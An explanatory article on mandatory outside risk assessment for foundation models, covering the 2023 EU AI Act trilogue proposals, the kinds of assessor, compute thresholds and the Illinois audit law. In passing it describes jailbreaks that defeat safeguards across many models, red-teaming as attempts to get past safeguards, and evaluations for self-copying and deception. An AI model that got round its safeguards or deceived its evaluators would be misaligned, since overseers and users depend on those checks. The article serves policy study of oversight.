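# Mandatory independent risk assessment for foundation models and high-impact foundation models

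## Foundation models, risk assessment and the three kinds of assessor

Under mandatory independent risk assessment, the law requires AI developers to have people outside the company judge what harm a model could do and whether its safeguards are good enough. EU negotiators debated such a requirement in 2023 as part of a plan that reserved the heaviest obligations for an upper tier of "high-impact" models. Illinois enacted the first audit mandate in the United States in July 2026.

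Foundation models are AI models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The developer pays for an enormous amount of data and computation, and other companies then build products on the resulting model. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models. EU law calls them "general-purpose AI models". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats the two terms as synonyms and reserves "frontier model" for the most capable foundation models. Statutes tend to identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

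### Why one flaw reaches many products

Customers use Claude on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface, and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, uses this example to show why a developer needs to know more than a model's name to repair a fault. Faults can also spread from a model to the products built on it. If a certain phrasing makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse, the same phrasing may work in every one of those products, unless the product's maker has added a filter. People using the products may not know that they run on a foundation model.

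Some faults also affect models from more than one developer. Researchers have shown that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) written for one language model can work on many others. Longpre and colleagues call these universal flaws and point out that whoever finds one must report it to each company separately, because the companies do not share reports with each other by default.

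This is the main reason for inspecting the model as well as the products. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a repair made "upstream", in the model, improves many "downstream" applications at once. They add that an audit of a company building on somebody else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. They also want assessments of particular sectors and deployments, because it is hard to see from the developer's premises how a hospital or a bank will use the model.

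### Risk assessment in four steps

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, sets out a four-step cycle in which developers identify the risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

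A hypothetical company trains a model that reads computer code unusually well. It identifies a risk that someone with little training might use the model to find exploitable flaws in hospital software. To analyse this risk, it gives a group of novices forty programs, each with one planted flaw. They find 5 of the flaws working alone and 18 with the model's help. The company also estimates how many people might attempt this and what an attack on a hospital would cost. It then compares the result with a limit it wrote down in advance, which is that the model may not more than double the number of flaws novices find. The model increased that number 3.6 times, so the risk is unacceptable. The company treats the risk by training the model to refuse such requests and by monitoring accounts for repeated attempts, then runs the test again. This time the novices find 7 flaws, 1.4 times the unaided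 figure, and the company releases the model.

Strictly, the first three steps are the assessment and the last is mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the general risk management standard ISO 31000 and adds a planning stage before these steps, in which an organisation sets the scope and its criteria for acceptable risk. The order matters because if the company in the example had waited for its results and then chosen "no more than four times", it could have released the model without safeguards. The Commission's code accordingly calls for developers to describe and justify their acceptance criteria in a written safety framework. It also calls for the full cycle at least once before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests throughout the model's life.

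Each figure in the example depends on choices made by the company, which stood to earn money from the release. The company picked the forty programs and the novices, and it judged that doubling was tolerable. It also decided how hard the testers should try to get around the refusals in the second round, where a lazy attempt would have produced a low number too. Outside assessment is meant to deal with this conflict of interest, but how well it does so depends on what the outsider may look at and change.

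### Evaluation, red-teaming, audit, conformity assessment, certification

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, as the experiment with the novices did. (Risk managers use the word differently. In the scheme that Ziosi and colleagues follow, "risk evaluation" is the step of comparing a risk with the criteria.) Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, calls this adversarial testing and describes it as structured attempts to get past safeguards using the techniques that malicious actors might use. Evaluations and red-teaming both produce evidence, but deciding whether a model is safe enough also requires a limit to compare that evidence with.

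An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard and ends in a reported conclusion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, specifies that the requirements exist before the audit starts. An auditor in the example might ask whether the company ran every test that its safety framework promises, and whether the results support the decision to release. The auditor could do much of this without using the model.

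Conformity assessment means checking a product against legal requirements before sale. The ISO/IEC definition is wider and covers any demonstration, by testing, inspection or other means, that something meets specified requirements. The AI Act's definition is narrower than either because it covers only the Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which excludes foundation models as such. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that the requirements are met. When a company makes that statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration".

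### First, second and third parties

Bommasani and colleagues sort assessors by their relation to the developer. In a first-party assessment the developer examines its own model. In a second-party assessment a contractor does so for the developer. A third-party assessor has no such tie, and the California report claims three strengths for this last kind:

- Scale. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks in these models, far more than any company employs or hires.
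- Diversity. Developers' staff come disproportionately from certain places and backgrounds, and people from elsewhere, or from other disciplines, notice things that the staff miss.
- Independence. An assessor with no commercial or contractual entanglement with the developer can be forthright.

These are good reasons to protect outside researchers, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. They apply less well to a law that requires each developer to hire an auditor, because a single appointed firm lacks the scale and diversity of a large group of researchers. The auditor could still be independent, but to work inside a company it will normally need a contract with that company. Under the California report's wording, a contractor is a second party, so the contract weakens the auditor's claim to independence.

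The ISO/IEC vocabulary instead defines a second party as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a prospective buyer. A third party has no user's interest and is independent of the provider. Independence means freedom from another's control or authority, which a contract does not rule out. An audit firm that the developer pays but cannot direct may therefore be a third party under ISO/IEC and a second party under the California report. ISO/IEC treats impartiality, which includes freedom from conflicts of interest, as separate from independence. This separation is sensible because a firm the developer does not control may still want to be hired again.

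Being external guarantees little under either scheme. Suppose the company in the example is short of staff in the month before release and hires a security consultancy to run the novice experiment. The company writes the test script, chooses the dates and receives the results in confidence. The testers all work for another firm, but they may not change the test or publish its results. The Frontier Model Forum could count this as third-party assessment, since it includes outsiders who only add capacity during busy periods of testing. Bommasani and colleagues would call it second-party. Under ISO/IEC it is a first-party activity, because work that an outside body does for the provider and under its control counts as the provider's own. The ISO/IEC label is the most informative of the three here, because the company still controls all the choices that worried an outsider in the original example.

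Brundage and colleagues report that when developers do give outsiders non-public information, they usually do it under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to be open about whether they pay an external tester and whether they restrict what the tester may disclose. They cite the research group Epoch's assessment of OpenAI's o3 model on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as an incident that showed the need for such norms.

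### Degrees of compulsion

Laws and proposals also differ in how hard they push. Five degrees cover most of them.

| Degree | What the developer owes | Can it release a model that no outsider has assessed? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing | Yes, without comment |
| Disclose whether it was done | A statement of whether an outsider assessed the model | Yes, if it admits as much |
| Do it or explain why not | An outside assessment, or an acceptable reason for its absence | Yes, with the reason |
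| Must be done | An outside assessment, whatever the result | Not without breaking the rule |
| Must be passed before release | A favourable result before the model reaches the market | No, and an unfavourable result blocks release too |

How far risk assessment should be compulsory is a separate question from who should do it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received differing views on both when it asked for comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records that BSA, a software industry group, favoured mandatory impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. GovAI, a research centre, wanted the law to require third-party audits of foundation models and of their developers' governance, before and after deployment. Others opposed any mandate and preferred self-assessment. The agency itself backed requirements for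 independent evaluation "where warranted", as a check on false claims and risky AI.

The Frontier Model Forum's position is a clear example of voluntary assessment. It says its members arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate", at the times and depths they think most likely to produce a useful signal. A disclosure rule changes less than it may appear to, because a developer can comply by disclosing that it has had no outside assessment. The pressure to get one comes from those who read the disclosure, such as large customers or insurers.

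A "do it or explain why not" rule is harder to judge from its text, because its effect depends on which explanations count. The Commission's code is close to this kind of rule. As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, developers who sign must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the developer cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. How much this requires depends on how narrowly the regulator reads those exceptions, and a lenient one could accept a few unanswered emails as "reasonable efforts". Signing is optional, because the code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act.

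The step from "must be done" to "must be passed" is the largest on the scale. A developer that only has to undergo assessment may receive a damning report and release the model anyway. The report then has its effect through publicity, liability or a regulator's later action. A duty to pass also requires a pass mark, assessors whose verdict has legal force, and enough assessors to avoid delays of months. The EU has had trouble setting up such a system even for the high-risk systems to which its conformity assessment rules apply. A recital in the Council of the EU text of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks. The amendments are now in force as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

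## The 2023 proposal for outside assessment of high-impact models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use and placed few requirements on companies that only supplied the underlying model. ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022. Days later the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, settled on a negotiating position that still regulated general-purpose AI based on its high-risk uses. By the time the European Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, its members wanted duties for foundation models themselves. The three institutions had to agree on one text, and for the next six months they bargained in closed meetings called trilogues over how much to require of model developers, including whether outsiders should assess the models.

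### Parliament: independent experts for every model

Article 28b of Parliament's text set rules for all foundation models, whatever their size. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary written soon after the final deal, the main duty would require developers to design, test and analyse a model to identify and reduce its foreseeable harm to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to involve independent experts in this work and document the risks they could not remove.

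An expert can be involved without assessing anything. The company in the earlier example could have paid two academics for an afternoon's comments on its test plan and claimed to involve independent experts, while still choosing the programs, the novices and the limit itself. A stricter requirement was also hard to defend because the article covered every foundation model, including those made by start-ups, and a full outside assessment would burden start-ups far more than OpenAI or Google. The Council's negotiators responded by dividing the models into tiers.

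### The Spanish presidency's register of testers

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. On 17 October it sent their ambassadors a note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), with "landing zones" for a deal on foundation models, meaning outlines without legal drafting. A week later an association of European AI companies responded with a statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), which describes the three tiers:

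- All foundation models. Developers would document the model and its training, test it on benchmarks and record the results of their own red-teaming.
- "Very capable" foundation models, which the law would pick out by training compute. These would also face external red-teaming.
- General-purpose AI systems in wide use, which the law would pick out by their number of registered business or retail users.

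The new element was a scheme for "vetted red-testers". A future AI Office would check the expertise of people and organisations that wanted to test models professionally by attacking them, and would register those it approved. Developers that needed external red-teaming could then consult the register. The presidency borrowed the idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms to prioritise reports of illegal content from approved "trusted flaggers". The Office would also bring in independent experts for audits. Levies on the very capable models and the widely used systems could pay for the Office's extra staff.

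With such a register, the regulator decides who is eligible and the developer picks from the list. This would exclude incompetent testers and perhaps those most obviously friendly to the developer. By itself, it would not have changed much in the earlier security consultancy case, because the consultancy could have passed a check of its "expertise and competence" and still followed the company's instructions. The European AI Forum complained that the process was not clear enough. This was a reasonable complaint, since much depends on who writes the test plan and who receives the results.

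### "Internal or external" testers

In November the presidency turned its outline into legal text and renamed "very capable" models "high-impact" models. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) dates the draft to 5 November and says that it reserved the stricter duties for the most powerful models, most of them made outside Europe. Two days later, the law firm Akin summarised the plans for supervision in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Under these plans, the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties for foundation models, and could demand access to a model. For high-impact models, it would have to use adversarial evaluations by "internal or qualified external red teams".

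The "or" is the most important word in that sentence. Akin's summary doesn't make entirely clear whose staff count as internal, but in discussions of red-teaming the word normally means the developer's own. On that reading, a company could meet the requirement without giving any outsider access to the model, and the qualification that external teams had to meet would apply only to companies that chose to use them.

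Before the next draft, France, Germany and Italy publicly opposed binding rules for foundation models. *EU AI Act update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023) reports that the Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November that used the term "general-purpose AI models" instead. The presidency used the same term in its text of 28 November, a second Council of the EU note with the same title as the first. The presidency said this text took account of the latest feedback from the member states. The upper tier now covered general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk".

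Developers in this tier would assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack and help the Commission prepare codes of practice. They could show compliance by following such a code. None of these duties mentions an outside assessor. External testing appears in an annex on technical documentation, under which developers would describe, "where applicable", their measures for "(internal and/or external) adversarial testing". A developer that tests only with its own employees would satisfy this by describing that testing, and one that has done no adversarial testing could argue that the item does not apply. The presidency acknowledged the change, telling the member states that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations".

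The draft still provided for independent experts, but the regulator would appoint them. The AI Office could evaluate a model itself or have experts do so. They had to be independent of every AI provider and publish a declaration of their interests. A developer that refused them access risked a fine, and if they found a serious systemic risk, the Office could restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In one respect this is stronger than anything in the October note, because the developer has no say in choosing the experts. But the Office could use this power only to investigate systemic risks, or to judge a developer's compliance when the developer's own information was insufficient. Independent experts might therefore never assess a model that raised no concerns, although finding unsuspected harm is a large part of the purpose of routine assessment.

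### Stanford's compromise, item by item

On 1 December, five days before the final trilogue was due, a group at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *Towards compromise* (2023), which proposed a complete two-tier scheme. Rishi Bommasani, later an author of the California report, led the group. They had looked for what the negotiators already agreed on and found that Parliament, Spain and even the three dissenting governments accepted transparency in some form. The lower tier therefore consists almost entirely of disclosure requirements.

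Under this tier every commercial or well-resourced developer would register its models in a public EU database and publish a report on each. The report would give:

- the model's name, size, and types of input and output
- the sources of its training data, with a summary
- the computing power, hardware and time that went into training
- the energy used and emissions, or else who runs the hardware and where
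- its main capabilities and limitations, and its results on public and industry benchmarks
- foreseeable risks with the safeguard against each, and an explanation for any risk left without one
- the distribution channels and member states in which it is available
- the legal terms, and the permitted and prohibited uses and users

People who use the model through a user interface should also know that they are dealing with an AI system and which content is machine-generated. The group wanted exemptions for students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic teams.

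The group then informally estimated the cost of each item on the list. It rated most items "minimal cost", reasoning that a developer already knows its model's size or tracks its computing bill. It rated data sources, the data summary, and risks and mitigations "some cost". The estimates leave out the cost of lawyers. This omission is serious for data sources in particular, because the group concedes that disclosing them may expose a developer to liability. The group used the estimates mainly to challenge companies that called compliance expensive to name the items that were "especially onerous".

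The high-impact tier was for models with a demonstrated effect on society, and it left the threshold to the AI Office. It would add the following duties:

- A longer public report. This would state which behaviours the developer permits, restricts and prohibits in the model, how the model performs in a set of risk categories that the AI Office determines, and how the company manages risk.
- Internal red-teaming, with the results going to the AI Office.
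- External auditing. The developer would give "sufficient model access" to "approved independent third-party auditors".
- Rules on data governance, energy efficiency and cybersecurity.
- Safeguards against generating illegal content.
- Reporting of harms to a central government platform, and a way for users and outsiders to report them as well.

The risk evaluations deserve more attention than they got. The AI Office would write templates that specify the acceptable tests for each category of risk. The developer would still run the tests but could no longer decide what counts as a fair one, which was one of the choices that made the earlier example suspect. A company could publicly fail such a test even if no auditor were involved.

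The AI Office would run a certification process to decide which auditors were independent and qualified enough. It would also decide the level of access case by case, after consulting the developer and the auditors. Read literally, the proposal only requires the developer to provide access. It does not specify when an audit must take place, which standard the auditor applies, who reads the report or what happens if the findings are bad. On the scale of compulsion set out earlier, the proposal reaches "must be done" at most, and only if the AI Office ensures that an audit takes place.

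Bommasani's group took the auditing item from the Spanish position and said that it had replaced some of Parliament's more substantive requirements with internal red-teaming, third-party auditing and the reporting of harms. The group could not "confidently price" this tier, but expected the burden to be marginal compared with the cost of building and running such models. That is plausible if the burden consists of auditors' fees. But developers were at least as worried about leaked secrets and delayed releases, and a comparison with the cost of building a model does not address either concern. The group described the text as an attempt to find common ground and wrote that "it is not our view on what constitutes ideal regulation".

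### Demands for a pass before release

Several civil-society groups wanted more than any negotiator had offered. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, was the first. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked in July for third-party conformity assessment of all general-purpose AI systems. The Council's position already provided for conformity assessment, but by "internal control", meaning that the developer checks itself. Brakel and Uuk wanted a notified body (an organisation that a member state designates to check products) to examine the developer's quality management and technical documentation. Accredited auditors would test for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons, unethical behaviour and risks to society as a whole, then "sign off on mandatory certification" before deployment. Certification would require the developer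 to show adequate safeguards and disclose any remaining risks.

Brakel and Uuk argued, in part, that the developers were better able to bear the cost of assessment because they were among the best-funded companies in the world, while the small European firms building on their models had no means of inspecting them. They also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the need for independent audits before launch. They compared AI with aviation, where the risk of a fatality fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. The comparison shows that a heavily regulated industry can grow, but not how much of the safety improvement came from regulation, or from outside certification in particular.

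The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body based in London and Brussels, reached much the same position by October in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023). It called for notified bodies, supported by accredited auditors, to assess foundation models before they reach the market. The assessors would have full access to the model's programming interface and to data, and the developer would have to prove that the model was safe. Approved models would be released only in stages and with limits on use, and regulators could halt the release if serious problems emerged. The institute cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that companies can game a single check, and wanted vetted researchers to keep inspecting models after release.

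It supported this with the strong empirical claim that assessments by developers and their contractors have "consistently been proven" worse than those by accredited outsiders or governments. As evidence, it cites a review of research on financial auditors' independence and a study of how competition for customers corrupts business practices, neither of which is about AI. The study also raises a difficulty for the institute's own plan, because accredited auditors whom developers select and pay have customers to please too.

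A third group, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), proposed strict duties for a narrower set of models. Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, called for a separate class of "frontier models", with an initial threshold of 10^24 operations that only seven models then exceeded. Bas went further than Parliament, which wanted experts involved, by calling for "model evaluation conducted by independent experts". Third parties would also do the red-teaming, to avoid conflicts of interest. The evaluators would look for capabilities such as self-copying and deception, and for any tendency to cause extreme harm. They would report to the AI Office, and their results would be crucial in deciding whether the model was safe to sell.

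Bas also wanted the tests to cover what happens after release, when customers retrain a model or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. He wanted them standardised so that the outcome depended as little as possible on the auditor's or the company's discretion. This proposal would have been the easiest of the three to staff, since a small group of evaluators might be able to assess seven models. The other two would have required every new foundation model to go through an assessment system that did not yet exist.

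### The case against

The trilogue deadlocked over foundation models on 10 November. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that would have kept rules for foundation models out of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without sanctions, and objected to "untested norms". According to Technology's Legal Edge, they argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, which would keep it technology-neutral and risk-based.

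The norms were untested, since no developer had gone through a compulsory outside assessment and nobody knew what one would find or how long it would take. But a code of conduct for foundation models was just as new. The argument about risk is even weaker, because faults in a model spread to the applications built on it. Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to place all burdens on the makers of those applications, given that model developers can often dictate the terms of the contract.

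Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, asked how a rule could be mandatory without a means of enforcing it. He blamed the three governments' position on pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. He called the plan little more than a declaration of lofty principles, which goes a little far because the governments' paper ruled out sanctions only at the start. Parliament's negotiators gave a more practical reply. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they would accept a code of conduct only alongside basic obligations, such as giving technical information to the companies that build on a model.

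Aleph Alpha's position was more complicated than Bareis suggests. In October it had joined the European AI Forum's statement, which rejected the presidency's compute threshold as a poor guide to risk but proposed compulsory outside testing. Developers of "closed" models would have to undergo regular red-teaming by vetted testers before release and give the results to the AI Office. Independent auditors would later check their compliance. A developer could avoid these requirements by publishing its model with documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use. This exemption would have suited companies with open models, and it is hard to justify on safety grounds because a developer cannot take back a published model if it later fails a test. Still, the statement shows that some European companies did not consider outside assessment unworkable in itself.

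The unsigned industry paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* made the most detailed case against the proposal. It accepted that developers should assess risk, perhaps with internal red-teaming, but called mandates for universal red-teaming by external parties "disproportionate". It said that there were too few qualified people and no settled industry standards for how much access testers should get, which weaknesses they should look for or how they should disclose them. It also warned that testers who worked for several developers would learn the secrets of each, and that publishing the weaknesses they found could help attackers. The paper further pointed to the design of the AI Act, under which most companies assess their own products and regulators check them afterwards, and argued that access to a company's systems should stay "a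 measure of last resort". Instead of a mandate, it proposed that the Commission develop a code of practice with industry and AI experts.

Supporters of outside assessment could answer some of these objections. The AI Office could define the tests, as Stanford CRFM proposed, and the presidency's November draft required its experts to keep information confidential and work through remote access. The industry paper's alternative on disclosure was unconvincing, because developers would reveal their red-teaming methods but not the results, and a regulator could see that a company had tested its model but not whether the model had done well. The shortage of testers was a stronger objection. A register of qualified people would not increase their number, and the Ada Lovelace Institute could only hope that auditors and regulators would learn on the job, as it said the US Food and Drug Administration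 had done.

On 23 November, about thirty digital industry organisations objected to having a separate tier for high-impact models. Their letter, reported in Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023), said the concept of a high-impact model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof". They preferred rules on sharing information and helping companies along the supply chain to comply. Stanford CRFM responded by proposing that the AI Office set the threshold and revise it quickly. This addressed changing technology, but in proposing it Stanford CRFM conceded that nobody could yet say where the threshold should be. The industry was also divided. According to Stanford CRFM, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller firms, favoured requirements for foundation models.

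Researchers and campaigners meanwhile supported the Spanish presidency. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* reproduces part of a joint letter that praised the Spanish proposal as a balanced refinement of Parliament's position. On 28 November AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models would make the law "a historic failure". These appeals were mostly about whether the law would cover foundation models at all. The presidency had by then removed mandatory independent assessment from its draft, so covering foundation models would not guarantee that they were independently assessed.

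The deal of 8 December 2023 kept binding duties for foundation models, which it called general-purpose AI models, and replaced the high-impact tier with a category for models with systemic risk. Developers of models in that category would have to evaluate them and assess and mitigate the risks, but the deal did not require developers to use an independent assessor.

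## Which models count as high-impact

An upper tier needs a rule for which models belong in it. "High-impact" could refer to a model's capabilities, the computation used to train it, or the number of people and products that depend on it. Some American states also consider the developer's revenue. These measures select different models, and some become known too late to trigger an assessment before release.

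| Definition | What it measures | Who can check it | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Performance on tests | Anyone with enough access to the model | After training, with some forecasting earlier |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | The developer and whoever supplies its computers; others can estimate | Roughly, before training starts |
| Reach | Users and dependent applications | The developer and its distributors | After release |
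| Revenue | The developer's size | Accountants and tax authorities | After the end of the financial year |

Capability is closest to what a regulator cares about, and the AI Act as adopted makes it the basic criterion. As Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal critique of the Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the leading models improve, so on a strict reading a model could leave the category because a competitor released a better one, even though its own ability to find flaws in hospital software had not changed. It is also circular to test a model to find out whether it must be tested, although a short screening test could deal with that.

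Good screening tests are getting harder to write. The latest update from the evaluator METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. This makes it hard to say how large an improvement was, but it matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to separate models above a line from those below it.

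Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own figures and warned against relying on loss alone. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss might therefore give very different results in the experiment with the novices.

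Reach matters because even a mediocre model can spread a fault to thousands of products. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. But nobody can count users before release, so reach cannot trigger a pre-release assessment. At most, a regulator could infer a new model's reach from its predecessor's, which would work for OpenAI but not for a developer with no earlier model. Reach is a better trigger for repeat assessments after release.

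The American laws use a revenue threshold to spare small companies, so it measures the company rather than the model. They count only revenue from the preceding calendar year, and a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing falls below the $500 million threshold. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would cover a company that meets a capability requirement and any one of several size tests, such as having raised more than $1 billion in capital for AI or having more than 500 employees working on it. This definition would include the start-up, but it would take much longer to apply.

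### How to calculate training compute

California's frontier AI law requires a yearly review of its definitions. A notice inviting comments on them, the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists what the review must consider. It includes whether developers can tell before training or release that they are covered, how simple the rule is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two counts, because a developer has to plan its training run in advance and can use a standard approximation:

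compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it reads. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used.

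Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This amount of compute is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold used in California, New York and Illinois. The developer would need to train a model of this size on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. It would also have to count the compute for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which the formula does not cover.

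An outsider can check the result by multiplying together the number of chips, the speed they ran at and the time they ran for. If the invented company used 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 35 days, the total is again about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The outsider needs records from the company or its computing supplier to do this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws, notes that California's and New York's laws place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would have bound computing suppliers too.

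However, compute is a poor guide to capability, and it gets worse with time. Negotiators of the 2023 deal had debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. Soon after the deal, *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* noted that smaller models with more and better training data could already outperform larger ones, and predicted that a compute threshold would "decay over time". This had happened by December 2026. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of Anthropic's new models are therefore not "frontier models" under the American laws.

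Discussing the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) added that the figures include reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above that threshold. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and now thought some of them were below 10^26. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, public estimates are too unreliable for deciding whom the law covers.

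### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk.

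The Commission can also designate a model whose provider has not notified it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, point out that it can do this even if the model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission may consider the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, autonomy, test results and users. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation if it has new reasons.

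Letting developers rebut a high-impact classification makes sense when the trigger is as crude as training compute. Suppose most of the hypothetical model's 1.2 × 10^25 training operations went into learning to translate between 300 languages, and it is bad at nearly everything else. Its developer would have a fair case for removing it from the high-impact tier. But the evidence would probably come from the developer's own tests, so the conflict of interest that independent assessment is meant to address would also affect which models are classified as high-impact.

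Carey argues that the arrangement creates more uncertainty than it resolves, because a model is classed as either posing systemic risk or not, and the Commission has wide discretion to decide which. This is a real problem for a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations, because it cannot know whether the Commission will designate the model. But the same discretion lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that was trained with little compute.

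The Commission may also change the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve. Its July 2025 guidelines kept the threshold of 10^25 operations and added two rules of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations, and a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

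American regulators have less freedom to change the definitions. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology instead makes recommendations to the legislature, the first due by 1 January 2027. Illinois's emergency management agency may recommend updates in a yearly report starting in 2029.

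### Four hard cases

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a good test of these definitions because it is the one text that mandates audits. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

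A distilled model is a small model trained on a large model's answers. Suppose a company trains a model with 600 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.44 × 10^26 operations. It then uses this model to generate 5 trillion tokens of text and trains a 20-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 operations, far below any of the thresholds, although it may have much of what makes the large one dangerous. A recital in the AI Act also counts the computation used to generate training data, which adds about 6 × 10^24 operations here. The total is still under 10^25, so the EU could put this model in the upper tier only by designating it, and Illinois has no power to designate models.

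Fine-tuned models are easier to classify when one company does all the training. Illinois adds the operations from each stage together, so the company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting up the training. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and later given 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

A harder case is a bank with revenue of $2 billion that uses a trivial amount of compute to fine-tune another company's published model, which itself took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. California's definition of a frontier developer covers only someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold, which seems to exclude the bank. The Illinois definition lacks those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications",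 which include the original run. On a literal reading, the bank might need an annual safety audit. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid it, but the text doesn't settle the question. The EU's one-third rule is clearer, and under it the bank is not a provider.

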